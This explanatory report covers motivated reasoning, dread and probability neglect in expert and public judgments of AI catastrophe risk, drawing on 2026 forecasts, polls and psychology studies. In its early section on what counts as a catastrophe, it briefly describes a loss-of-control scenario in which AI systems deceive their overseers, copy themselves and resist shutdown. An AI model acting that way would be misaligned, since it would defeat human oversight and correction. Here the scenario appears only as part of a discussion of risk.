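# Motivated Reasoning in Expert and Public Judgments about AI Catastrophe

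## What people estimate about AI catastrophe, and why the estimates are hard to check

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which the wish to reach a particular conclusion affects how a person seeks, weighs or remembers evidence. People on both sides of the argument over whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe are often accused of it. In this report, "dismissal" means judging such a catastrophe too unlikely or too remote to deserve attention, and "alarm" means judging it likely or near enough to demand urgent action. Neither term implies that the judgment is wrong. Critics suspect that people who dismiss the risk have money, careers or peace of mind at stake, and that people who are alarmed by it enjoy drama or are trying to sell something.

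Informed people in the two camps give probabilities of AI catastrophe that differ by a factor of more than a hundred. These estimates can't soon be checked against what happens, as a forecast of tomorrow's rain can, and it takes some work even to establish that two people are estimating the same thing.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Most of the scenarios involve misuse, loss of control or accident. In misuse, people do harm with AI's help, for instance by designing a biological weapon or crippling a power grid. For loss of control, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes systems that deceive their overseers, copy themselves and resist attempts to shut them down. An accident could come from a faulty system in charge of critical infrastructure, even if nobody meant harm and the system didn't resist control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic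 AI Risks* (2025) uses finer divisions, covering six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk.

Forecasters also need a threshold for how much harm counts, and these thresholds vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) uses two. A "major harm event" kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. A "catastrophe" kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which today would mean over 800 million deaths.

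Extinction is more severe still, and forecasters were asked about it separately. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who works at the institute, explains that its researchers put extinction and the 10% threshold in different questions. In the 2022 tournament discussed there, extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left. "Existential catastrophe" includes both extinction and permanent collapse. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a study that brought together people concerned about AI and people sceptical of the danger, defined collapse as a world economy under $1 trillion a year, or a population under one million, for at least a million years. This definition would exclude a scenario in which AI systems seized power, ran a booming economy and kept some millions of humans alive without any say in their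 future, even though many worried people would call that exactly what they fear.

The choice of definition changes how large the disagreement looks. In that study, the concerned group's median (middle answer) for the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, a ratio of about 170. For the chance that more than 60% of humanity dies within some five-year period before 2100, the medians were 32% and 1%, a ratio of 32. For the chance that AI has severe negative effects on humanity at any time in the next thousand years, which included very low well-being or a major fall in population, the figures were 40% and 30%.

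### Where the estimates stood in 2026

The most detailed recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys in waves. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who are generalists who have made unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments of short-range questions. In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happened at all, had an even chance of happening by 2035. They most often expected it to result from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

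The estimates for a catastrophe are far smaller, and they depend heavily on how fast AI improves. In the panel's slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The middle row of the table gives the experts' answers with no scenario attached, which the Forecasting Research Institute quotes in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

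| Median expert's probability of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario attached | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a fivefold increase in risk from slow progress to rapid. That holds for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. Some of the apparent disagreement about danger may therefore be disagreement about how fast AI will progress. It would help to know how likely the experts think the rapid scenario is. LEAP's report presented an early figure as that probability, but *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the figure came from a different question, which asked panelists what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick "rapid" as the best description of events.

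Other groups give higher numbers. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. AI models now make such forecasts too. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecast from four leading models on 10 September 2026 was a 6% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, three times the experts' figure. Individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. One model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark that July, but the benchmark can only include questions with known answers, so it can't test forecasts about a catastrophe by 2050.

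Opinion polls seem to show a far more frightened public than LEAP does. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat). Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The 73% is the share of adults who are concerned, not an estimate of the risk, so comparing it with the experts' 2% doesn't show that either group is being unreasonable.

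The 73% is a share of people, and the 2% is the probability that the median expert assigned to an event. Concern depends on both how likely an outcome is and how bad it would be, so a person's level of concern can't be converted into a probability. Someone who puts extinction at 1% can sensibly be very concerned, since 1% of eight billion lives is eighty million. Someone else may put it at 20%, think that nothing can be done, and tell the pollster "not so concerned".

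Some polls ask people to grade the risk in words, which is closer to a probability but still isn't one. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll from mid-September in which 17% of respondents called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate. One respondent may use "moderate" to mean 2% and another to mean 40%, and the poll set no date. The 17% figure is still striking because three months earlier, LEAP's median member of the public gave only a 35% chance to an event that might kill 50 people. But the samples and questions differ, and the months between the two surveys were eventful, so the comparison proves little.

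### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems act in line with human goals and values), publicly replied that Coxon was right. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) quotes his reply: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%, but rated the risk from existing models as low. He saw the danger in later systems that improve themselves, for which Anthropic did not yet have a plan.

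According to Axios, Coxon's post drew over 110 million views. Other prominent figures had been stating similar odds for years. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, had put them at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk as high as 20%. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that week, now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

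Even in this exchange, the same estimate was given two different meanings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes that most people survive. Two days after Hubinger's post, the Forecasting Research Institute, whose work depends on careful definitions, cited the 25% as Amodei's estimate of human extinction.

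Many readers saw Hubinger's post as a blunder, or as fear marketing by a company about to sell shares to the public. Coxon had already denied that the warning was a stunt, and claimed that senior researchers sound calmer in the press than they do in private. In the Politico poll, though, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who talk about the end of humanity believe what they say, and 26% thought they were promoting their products.

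Another objection does not depend on motives. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) argues that a stated probability implies expertise and evidence, and that neither exists for AI catastrophe. During the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists could draw on earlier outbreaks and known biological mechanisms. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, so Gold considers "10%" a personal hunch that journalists mistake for a measurement. Gold accepts that AI poses serious risks and wants people to warn about them without using numbers.

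Gold is right about where the numbers come from, but the remedy is less convincing. "Serious risk" can cover both 1% and 20%, so using the phrase hides the disagreement without getting any closer to evidence. A bare figure, however, doesn't show how firmly its author holds it. Axios writes that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety giving one-in-ten odds of disaster for the next generation of aircraft.

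### Why the outcome will not settle it

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly credentialed analysts held fundamentally different views of how the cold war was going, which raised the question of what "expert" meant (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He responded by asking for probabilities, waiting, and scoring the forecasts against what happened.

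A probability in this sense is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly someone expects an event. One forecast on its own is hard to fault. If a forecaster gives rain a 20% chance and it rains, that was allowed for. Over many forecasts a pattern appears. A forecaster has good calibration if the events given a 20% chance happen about one time in five, those given 70% about seven times in ten, and so on. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, takes the gap between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), squares it, and averages over all the questions:

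Brier score = average of (forecast − result)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A 20% forecast of rain scores 0.04 if the day stays dry and 0.64 if it rains. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 without giving any information about whether it will rain.

Comparing forecasts with outcomes works well when there are enough questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched how often the events happened, although they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Those forecasts looked hours to years ahead, whereas AI catastrophe by 2100 is a single question that may not be resolved for most of a century.

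It is still possible to ask how much that single result would teach. A prior is the probability a person starts with before seeing a given piece of evidence. Often it comes from a reference class, a set of past cases that seem similar enough to count. The choice of class does a lot of work here. Someone who files AI under "new technologies" starts low, since no earlier technology has killed a tenth of humanity within five years. Someone who files it under "encounters between a more capable group and a less capable one" starts a good deal higher. Evidence then shifts the prior by way of the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. In terms of odds, the rule is a multiplication:

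new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose Ann puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 1% and Ben puts it at 20%, and the century passes without one. Ann had given that result a probability of 0.99 and Ben had given it 0.80, so the likelihood ratio in Ann's favour is 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24. An observer who began by thinking Ann and Ben equally likely to be right would raise the probability that Ann was right only from 50% to 55%. To reach odds of twenty to one in Ann's favour, the observer would need about fourteen such centuries in a row.

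The Brier score has the same problem. After the quiet century, Ann scores 0.0001, far better than Ben's 0.04 (lower is better). But even if 20% had been the best estimate anyone could have made, Ann would still have beaten Ben four times out of five. Shorter forecasts provide even less evidence. If Hubinger's figure is taken as exactly 10% and the decade passes safely, the likelihood ratio in favor of a rival who had called extinction impossible would be only 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

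A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, favouring Ben's estimate by 0.20/0.01, or twenty to one. But that evidence would come too late to be useful, and if the catastrophe were extinction, nobody would be left to compare the estimates.

Forecasts of smaller events can be scored sooner. By 2050 it should be clear whether a major harm event has happened. If one has, the experts' forecast of 62% will have scored better than the public's 35%, because it gave the event about 1.8 times the probability. Reasonable people could still draw opposite conclusions from the event about the risk of catastrophe. A person alarmed about AI might see a deadly failure as a step towards something worse, whereas some of the LEAP forecasters expected warning events to lead governments to impose protections before deaths came anywhere near 10% of humanity.

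Superforecasters earned that title on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and AI researchers earned their reputations by building systems. Neither record shows that someone can tell a 1% chance from a 20% chance on a question about 2100. Because estimates of AI catastrophe can't yet be scored against outcomes, anyone who suspects bias in one has to look for it in the reasoning, for instance by checking whether the forecaster holds welcome and unwelcome evidence to the same standard.

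## What motivated reasoning is and how to tell it from honest disagreement

To find a motive in someone else's reasoning, we need an account of how a wish could affect it. Researchers still build on Kunda's account in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which defines a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. The paper distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants to reach the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want to reach a particular conclusion. The same person can have both, as when a patient waiting for a biopsy result wants to know the truth and also wants the lump to be harmless.

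Accuracy goals make people think harder. In experiments that Kunda reviews, participants who expected to justify their judgments to others relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes, and they were less overconfident. But this helped only if they knew before they saw the evidence that they would have to justify themselves. Effort also does little for someone who lacks the right method. In one study, people who expected to defend their predictions were swayed more by irrelevant details than other participants were.

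The most important part of Kunda's theory is the limit it puts on directional goals. People can't believe something just because they want to. They try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they adopt the conclusion only if they succeed. They don't notice that they have used only part of what they know, or that they might have justified the opposite conclusion on another day.

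A 1989 experiment by Klein and Kunda shows that motives can bias people's judgments, but that evidence limits the bias. Participants watched a man get a perfect score in a history quiz and learned that he would be either their partner or their opponent in a later game. Those who expected him as a partner rated him better at history than those who expected to play against him. The second group gave luck more of the credit and rated the average student more highly, which made his score less impressive. Yet even they rated him above average, because they had just seen him answer everything correctly.

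A motivated believer will usually have reasons, and some of them may be good. People can build a case more easily when the evidence constrains them less, and evidence about AI catastrophe constrains them very little. *Sorting Fact from Fiction* (2026), a study of how people judge news on politicised topics, found more motivated reasoning on complex topics than on simple ones. Greater cognitive ability helped people judge news correctly overall, but it strengthened motivated reasoning on some topics. Kunda suspected that when people want a particular answer, even a strong wish to be right might add to their bias, because they could put the extra effort into justifying that answer. Nobody had seriously tested this idea as of 1990.

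### Where a wish can enter

What people want to be true can affect which information they look for. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, a review of the field, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) conclude that people generally prefer information that agrees with their views. Experts do this too, including clinical psychologists making a diagnosis. But the results vary considerably between studies, partly because people sometimes read opposing views to keep track of them. What someone chooses to read is therefore weak evidence of whether their reasoning is motivated.

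Once people have the information, they may hold the unwelcome part to a higher standard. Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spent longer on arguments against their beliefs, did more to refute them and judged them weaker. In a study by Sherman and Kunda, participants read about research showing either that caffeine hastened a serious disease or that it slowed the disease. Heavy caffeine users who read that it was harmful, and light users who read that it was protective, listed fewer strengths in the research than participants with nothing to fear from the findings. They still recognised which parts of the method were strong, but thought those parts were less strong than the other participants did.

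People can also stop checking as soon as they get an answer they like. Suppose a forecaster checks a worrying calculation up to three times, stopping at the first reassuring result, and relies only on the last check. If each check has an even chance of being reassuring, the last one will be reassuring seven times out of eight (1 − ½ × ½ × ½), even though each check was fair. Someone hoping for an alarming result could get one just as easily in the same way. A forecaster who counted all the checks, instead of only the last, would not be misled.

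Memory can be selective in a similar way. When researchers led students to think that introversion was desirable, the students recalled more times when they had been introverted, and recalled them faster. But Hutmacher and colleagues report that, across many studies, the tendency to remember welcome information better is small and inconsistent. People may have good reason to remember an awkward fact if they expect to have to respond to it.

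Hutmacher and colleagues consider biased evaluation the clearest sign of motivated reasoning, because a person with a motive might either avoid unwelcome information or study it closely. It is also the most studied sign.

### The capital punishment experiment

The best-known demonstration of biased evaluation is Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979). They recruited 48 undergraduates with firm views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two made-up studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other finding that it didn't. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared different states. The experimenters varied which method went with which result, so that neither side always had the better method.

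The students first saw only a study's result and rated how much it had changed their minds. Then they read about its method, along with criticisms and the researchers' replies, and rated how well the researchers had conducted the study and how convincing it was. They explained their ratings in writing, rated their change of mind again, and repeated these steps with the other study. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) reproduces the average quality ratings, on a scale from −8 to 8.

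| Study's finding | Rating by supporters of the death penalty | Rating by opponents |
|---|---|---|
| The death penalty deters murder | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| The death penalty does not deter murder | −1.6 | −0.3 |

Each group thought the study that supported its view was the better one. After reading both, supporters reported becoming 1.5 points more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points less so. Lord and colleagues concluded that the same mixed evidence had pushed the two sides further apart.

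One detail in the results fits Kunda's theory well. When the students had seen only a bare result, both groups moved towards it, even when they disliked it. They began to resist after reading the criticisms, which gave them reasons to reject the result.

The finding about ratings has replicated better than the finding about polarisation. When Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure with 118 people in 2014, they found almost the same gaps in how the two sides rated the studies, and each side again said it had become more extreme. But people are poor at judging how their own views have changed. Guess and Coppock report that no replication has found the two sides moving apart when researchers measured attitudes before and after. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) found that real polarisation occurred, but infrequently.

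The original experiment also had no control group, because every student read both studies. Guess and Coppock therefore randomly varied how many studies on each side a person read. Each extra study in favour of deterrence raised liberals' belief in it by 0.30 points on a seven-point scale, although liberals started more doubtful than conservatives. Each extra study against deterrence lowered conservatives' belief by 0.50 points. *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2021) argues from many randomised experiments that people on opposite sides usually move in the direction of the evidence by a similar small amount.

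Two groups that learn equally from each new piece of evidence will stay about as far apart, so a disagreement that lasts for years doesn't show that either side has stopped learning. Someone who criticizes an unwelcome study may also be learning from it.

### Disagreement without a motive

Before attributing the lopsided ratings to people's wishes, we should consider what else can lead people to disagree or make mistakes.

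Some mistakes have no wish behind them. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, gave 2,072 participants the part of director of an organisation that protects humanity from extinction. They had an imaginary $100 million to divide among three independent risks, and knew how likely each disaster was and how much the money would reduce it. Their task was to make it as likely as possible that none of the disasters happened. Humanity has to survive all three, so the chances multiply:

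chance of surviving everything = chance of surviving risk 1 × risk 2 × risk 3

This makes work on the deadliest risk more valuable than it looks. Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one risk and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% gives an overall chance of 9% × 40%, or 3.6%. Raising the 40% to 80% gives 4% × 80%, or 3.2%, even though the improvement seems much bigger. The best plan favours risks where the chance of survival is low relative to how much the money can improve it.

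Participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. The disasters were abstract, and participants had no obvious reason to favor one over another, though a critic could easily mistake their choices for denial of the worst danger. A simple rule of thumb, which weighs the chance of survival and the usefulness of the money separately, matched people's choices better than the correct calculation did. In a further experiment, Elga and colleagues told participants the factor by which the full budget would multiply each chance of survival, but the choices were no better. The researchers leave open why people use this rule.

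In other cases, the speaker reasons well but is insincere. An executive might have a careful, unbiased estimate of a danger but play it down in public to reassure investors, or play it up to make a product sound powerful. The suspicion that Hubinger's warning in September 2026 was marketing is a charge of this sort, as is Coxon's claim that senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. Either charge, if true, would be evidence about the speakers' honesty, but would be little evidence about how they reached their private views.

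Groups can also differ because of who joins them, which is a selection effect. Suppose a thousand people think honestly about AI and arrive at estimates of the probability of catastrophe between 0% and 50%. If only those with estimates above 10% think the problem is worth changing careers for, everyone who goes to work on AI safety will have an estimate above 10%, even though no one reasoned badly. A company that builds AI could attract optimists in the same way.

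Different priors can also widen a disagreement. Ann and Ben, from the earlier example, put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and 20%. Suppose both see evidence that is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. Ann moves to about 2% and Ben to about 33%. The gap has grown from 19 percentage points to 31, although both read the evidence the same way.

People who start with the same estimate can reach different estimates after the same warning if they trust its source differently. Suppose a reliable source warns with probability 0.8 if there is danger and 0.2 if there is none, while an unreliable source always warns. Tara and Sam both start out thinking there is a 10% chance of danger, but Tara is 90% sure the source is reliable, while Sam thinks there is only a 10% chance that it is.

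For Tara, the probability of hearing a warning is:

- if there is danger, 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82
- if there is no danger, 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28

The likelihood ratio is 0.82/0.28, or about 2.9, which takes her from 10% to about 25%. Sam's ratio is 0.98/0.92, or only about 1.07, so he moves from 10% to about 10.6%.

Tara might think Sam is in denial, and Sam might think Tara panics easily, but both have applied the rule correctly. They disagree about how reliable the source is, and to settle that they would need evidence about its record, which another warning can't supply.

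### Why wishes and beliefs are hard to separate

Starting beliefs can also affect how much people trust a source. Imagine two more readers who both give a source a 50% chance of being reliable, but one puts the danger at 5% and the other at 80%. If the source warns of danger, the first reader should lower their estimate of its reliability to about 19%, because by that reader's estimate a reliable source would probably have kept quiet. The second should lower theirs only to about 40%. If a researcher asked both to rate the source, the first reader would rate it much lower, as the students did with the study they disagreed with.

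Lord and colleagues' results could come from prior beliefs alone. Kunda acknowledged this possibility in 1990 and gave other examples. In two experiments, researchers told some students that a test had found an enzyme deficiency, which the researchers had made up. Those students rated the test as less accurate than did students whom it had cleared. This could be wishful thinking, but prior beliefs could also explain it, because most students are healthy and a healthy student has some reason to doubt a test that finds something wrong.

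Hutmacher and colleagues describe this as a problem of observational equivalence, meaning that two different causes would produce the same observations. People often already believe what they want to be true, so a report that pleases them tends to be one they would have found plausible anyway. Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, apply the point to American disagreement about climate change. They argue that the evidence fits motivated reasoning no better than it fits people who are all trying to be accurate but differ in which sources they find credible. Tara and Sam are an example of the second explanation. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) criticised the standard experiments on similar grounds, but did not conclude that motives have no effect on reasoning.

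MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, points out that not every bias in reading research is a fault. Someone with strong grounds for a belief should be harder to persuade out of it. But this defends resistance based on prior beliefs only if the grounds for those beliefs are good. A person who spent ten years choosing sources because they were comforting or thrilling may now update on each new report without error and still be badly wrong. The motive influenced which sources they chose, and no test of how they handle today's report will reveal that.

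### What would count as evidence of a motive

To detect motivated reasoning, a researcher needs a situation in which people's wishes would change their judgment but their honest prior beliefs would not. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2024) creates one by asking participants for their median estimate of a number on a political topic, meaning that they think the true answer is equally likely to be above or below it. Participants then receive a message that the answer is higher or lower than their estimate, and judge how likely it is that the message came from a truthful source rather than one that gives false answers.

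Each participant thinks the answer is equally likely to be above or below their own guess. To them, a truthful source therefore had a 50% chance of sending the message "higher". A false source sends it when the answer is lower, which also has a 50% chance. The likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.5, or 1, so the message should not change the participant's trust in the source. This holds for people with extreme beliefs as much as for moderates, because the message is always relative to the person's own guess. If people still trust "higher" more when a higher number suits their politics, their prior about the answer can't explain it.

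Thaler found this kind of politically motivated reasoning on immigration, income mobility, crime, racial discrimination, gender, climate change and gun laws. The method depends on people reporting their real median. A participant who thinks "higher" has a 60% chance of being correct, and who starts with even odds that the source is truthful, should raise those odds to 60% after the source says "higher". Careless answers would therefore add noise, but they would produce Thaler's result only if the errors lined up with people's politics. The method also needs questions with known answers, so it can't test beliefs about the chance of catastrophe by 2100. It might work for factual questions about AI on which each camp would prefer a particular answer.

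In a 2024 study described by Hutmacher and colleagues, Celniker and Ditto separated wishes from beliefs by asking people both whether they supported a policy and whether they thought it worked. Participants then judged the quality of a made-up study of the policy, and only some of them knew its results. Wishes and beliefs both contributed to bias in these judgments. But some people may have believed the policy worked because they supported it, or supported it because they believed it worked.

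Kunda tried to hold beliefs steady while changing what people had at stake. Participants read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Among men, who presumably had similar beliefs about caffeine but were not at risk, consumption made no difference. It also made no difference among women when the article described the risks as mild. The quiz experiment provides cleaner evidence, because chance alone determined whether a participant wanted the man to be good at history.

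Experimenters can hardly assign people at random to careers in AI safety or to large holdings of AI shares. For a particular person in the AI debate, the best available evidence of motivated reasoning is that they judge evidence by different standards depending on whether it supports their view. For example, someone might dismiss a survey of AI researchers as guesswork when its median estimate is inconvenient, but cite a survey with the same flaws when its estimate is convenient. One such case could be an oversight, and a real difference in quality between the surveys would excuse it, but a long run of cases that all favour the same side is harder to excuse. Strong disagreement, an extreme estimate or a financial interest is much weaker evidence, because each is also common among people who reason honestly. Even good evidence that a motive influenced a belief would not settle whether the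 belief is true.

The example of the two readers suggests a way to check for a changing standard, which is to see how each reader responds when the source gives no warning. An unreliable source always warns, so a source that doesn't must be reliable. Tara and Sam should then both lower their estimate of the danger from 10% to about 2.7%, however much they trusted the source beforehand. If Sam dismisses warnings because "they always say that", he should lower his estimate when they don't. If Tara accepts the source's warnings but ignores its silence, she isn't treating it as reliable.

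## How dread affects the judgment of risk

Feelings can affect a person's judgment even when they don't want to reach a particular conclusion. Hardly anyone wants AI to cause a catastrophe, but someone who finds the idea frightening may come to think it more likely, and someone else may find it so unpleasant that they stop thinking about it. Psychologists use "dread" to describe risks that feel uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and catastrophic. A scenario in which AI escapes human control and kills much of humanity has all these features.

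### How people rated thirty hazards

Cars kill far more people each year than nuclear power does, but many people feel that nuclear power is more dangerous. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) investigated why. They recruited 76 people through the League of Women Voters in Oregon and gave them a list of 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, handguns and nuclear power. Some participants judged how risky each item was, and others judged how much it benefited society. They gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item judged twice as risky as the safest one got 20.

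Everyone then rated each item on nine seven-point scales. Six covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon it kills, how well the people exposed understand it, how well science understands it, how far people can control it through skill, and how new it is. The other three covered whether it kills people one at a time or many at once, whether people can think about it calmly or feel gut-level dread, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

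Many of these ratings were correlated. For example, participants usually thought that people could control the risks they took voluntarily. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a few dimensions that could explain such correlations. Here it found two, which together accounted for 80% of the variation in the average ratings. Researchers came to call them "unknown risk" and "dread risk". Hazards scored high on the unknown dimension if they were new, slow to do harm and poorly understood. They scored high on dread if they were likely to be fatal, could kill many people at once and provoked a gut reaction. Nuclear power was an outlier on both. In Slovic's later work, including *Perception of Risk* (1987), dread also covered a lack of control and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits.

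Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated the study in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online. The order of the hazards from safest to riskiest had barely changed in 35 years (rank correlation 0.83), and the same two dimensions appeared. Dread accounted for 37% of the variation in the ratings, up from 21%. Nuclear power was still highly dreaded, but it had fallen to tenth out of 30 on the unknown dimension.

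Fox-Glassman and Weber's replication gives only mixed support for the common claim that people fear what they don't understand. Participants judged hazards riskier if they scored higher on dread, but less risky if they scored higher on the unknown dimension. They put smoking and handguns, both familiar hazards, near the top for risk. When Fox-Glassman and Weber analysed the nine scales separately, newer hazards seemed riskier than older ones that were otherwise similar, but that estimate is uncertain because the scales overlap and the study covered only 30 hazards.

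Both studies also analysed average ratings for each hazard. Dread may explain why the average person rates nuclear power as riskier than skiing, without explaining why one person fears nuclear power more than their neighbour. People who disagree about AI are judging the same hazard, so these results apply to them only indirectly.

### Why experts and laypeople disagreed

In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein compared how three groups of laypeople and a group of professional risk assessors ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power first, and members of a business and community club ranked it eighth. The experts ranked it much lower, but they judged X-rays, surgery, swimming and electric power to be riskier than the laypeople did.

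The experts' risk ratings followed annual deaths so closely that the experts seem to have treated the two as the same thing. Their ratings were unrelated to any of the nine scales. But for students and League members, the researchers could predict risk ratings almost perfectly from dread, the chance that a mishap would be fatal, and the participants' own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years.

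Slovic and colleagues asked people how many deaths each technology caused in an average year and how many times worse a disastrous year would be. For nuclear power, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official study of reactor safety had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it happening in the next year. Prompt deaths exclude later cancers, which some respondents may have been counting. The researchers concluded that the potential for disaster explained much or all of the gap between nuclear power's perceived risk and its death toll.

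So the laypeople were giving weight to a rare disaster that annual deaths hardly reflect, not simply overestimating how often nuclear power kills. A technology that kills nobody for fifty years and then a million people in one year has an excellent safety record until the accident. Laypeople may have exaggerated how bad a reactor accident could be, but they were right that a low average death toll doesn't rule out a year with a very high one.

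A lack of dread can mislead people too. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012), surveys consistently find that the public considers nuclear power and nuclear waste high risks, but considers medical X-rays and radon, a naturally occurring radioactive gas, much lower ones. Most radiation experts are less worried than the public about the nuclear industry and more worried about X-rays and radon. All four involve radiation, so radiation alone can't explain the public's fear. The Bulletin attributes the difference to trust in the people who manage a technology and to its direct personal benefits. If the experts are right about radon, someone who judges its risk by feeling will worry too little about it.

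### How learning about benefits changes perceived risk

Some psychologists think that people often judge a risk by their general feeling about its source, so that they see what they like as safe and useful and what they dislike as dangerous and useless. This shortcut, called the affect heuristic, would explain why people tend to see riskier technologies as less beneficial. In reality, riskier technologies might well be more beneficial, since societies have little reason to keep a technology that is both dangerous and useless.

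In *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, Finucane and colleagues (2000) ran two experiments to test whether people rely on their feelings when judging risks and benefits. In one, some participants made their judgments under time pressure, which leaves less room for analysis. The inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit became stronger, as expected if people were relying on their feelings. In the other, participants read about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power. Those told that a technology was very beneficial judged it less risky, and those told that it was very risky judged it less beneficial.

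*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the information experiment in two larger studies covering three technologies. It again found a strong inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit, except that telling people a technology had few benefits did not make them think it riskier.

For AI, the replication supports the prediction that a sales pitch for its benefits would change people's view of its dangers. It does not support the prediction that a claim that AI is useless would also change that view, as it should if the heuristic were equally strong in every direction. A person who hears that AI will cure diseases may therefore come to think it safer, although a system that can cure diseases might also be able to help design them.

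Some of these inferences could be sensible. If someone learns that a machine is unreliable, they should think it both more dangerous and less useful. The experiments show that information about either danger or usefulness changes judgments of the other, but they don't show that the change is always a mistake.

### When probability stops mattering

Strong feelings may also make people less sensitive to how likely an outcome is. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Rottenstreich and Hsee asked students to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When both were certain, 70% preferred the money, but when students had a 1% chance of getting the prize they chose, 65% preferred the kiss.

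In another of their experiments, participants said how much they would pay to avoid a bad outcome. The typical participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For an electric shock, the amounts were $7 and $10. The shock was 99 times as likely in the second case, but participants offered less than one and a half times as much to avoid it.

In his 2002 paper "Probability Neglect," the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described people's tendency to neglect the probability of an outcome they dread. He asked law students how much they would pay to eliminate a small cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When he described the cancer plainly, the median answer was $25 for a risk of one in a million and $100 for a risk of one in 100,000. When he described it in gruesome detail, the median was $100 for both risks. The mean still rose with the risk, so these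 students hadn't ignored probability completely.

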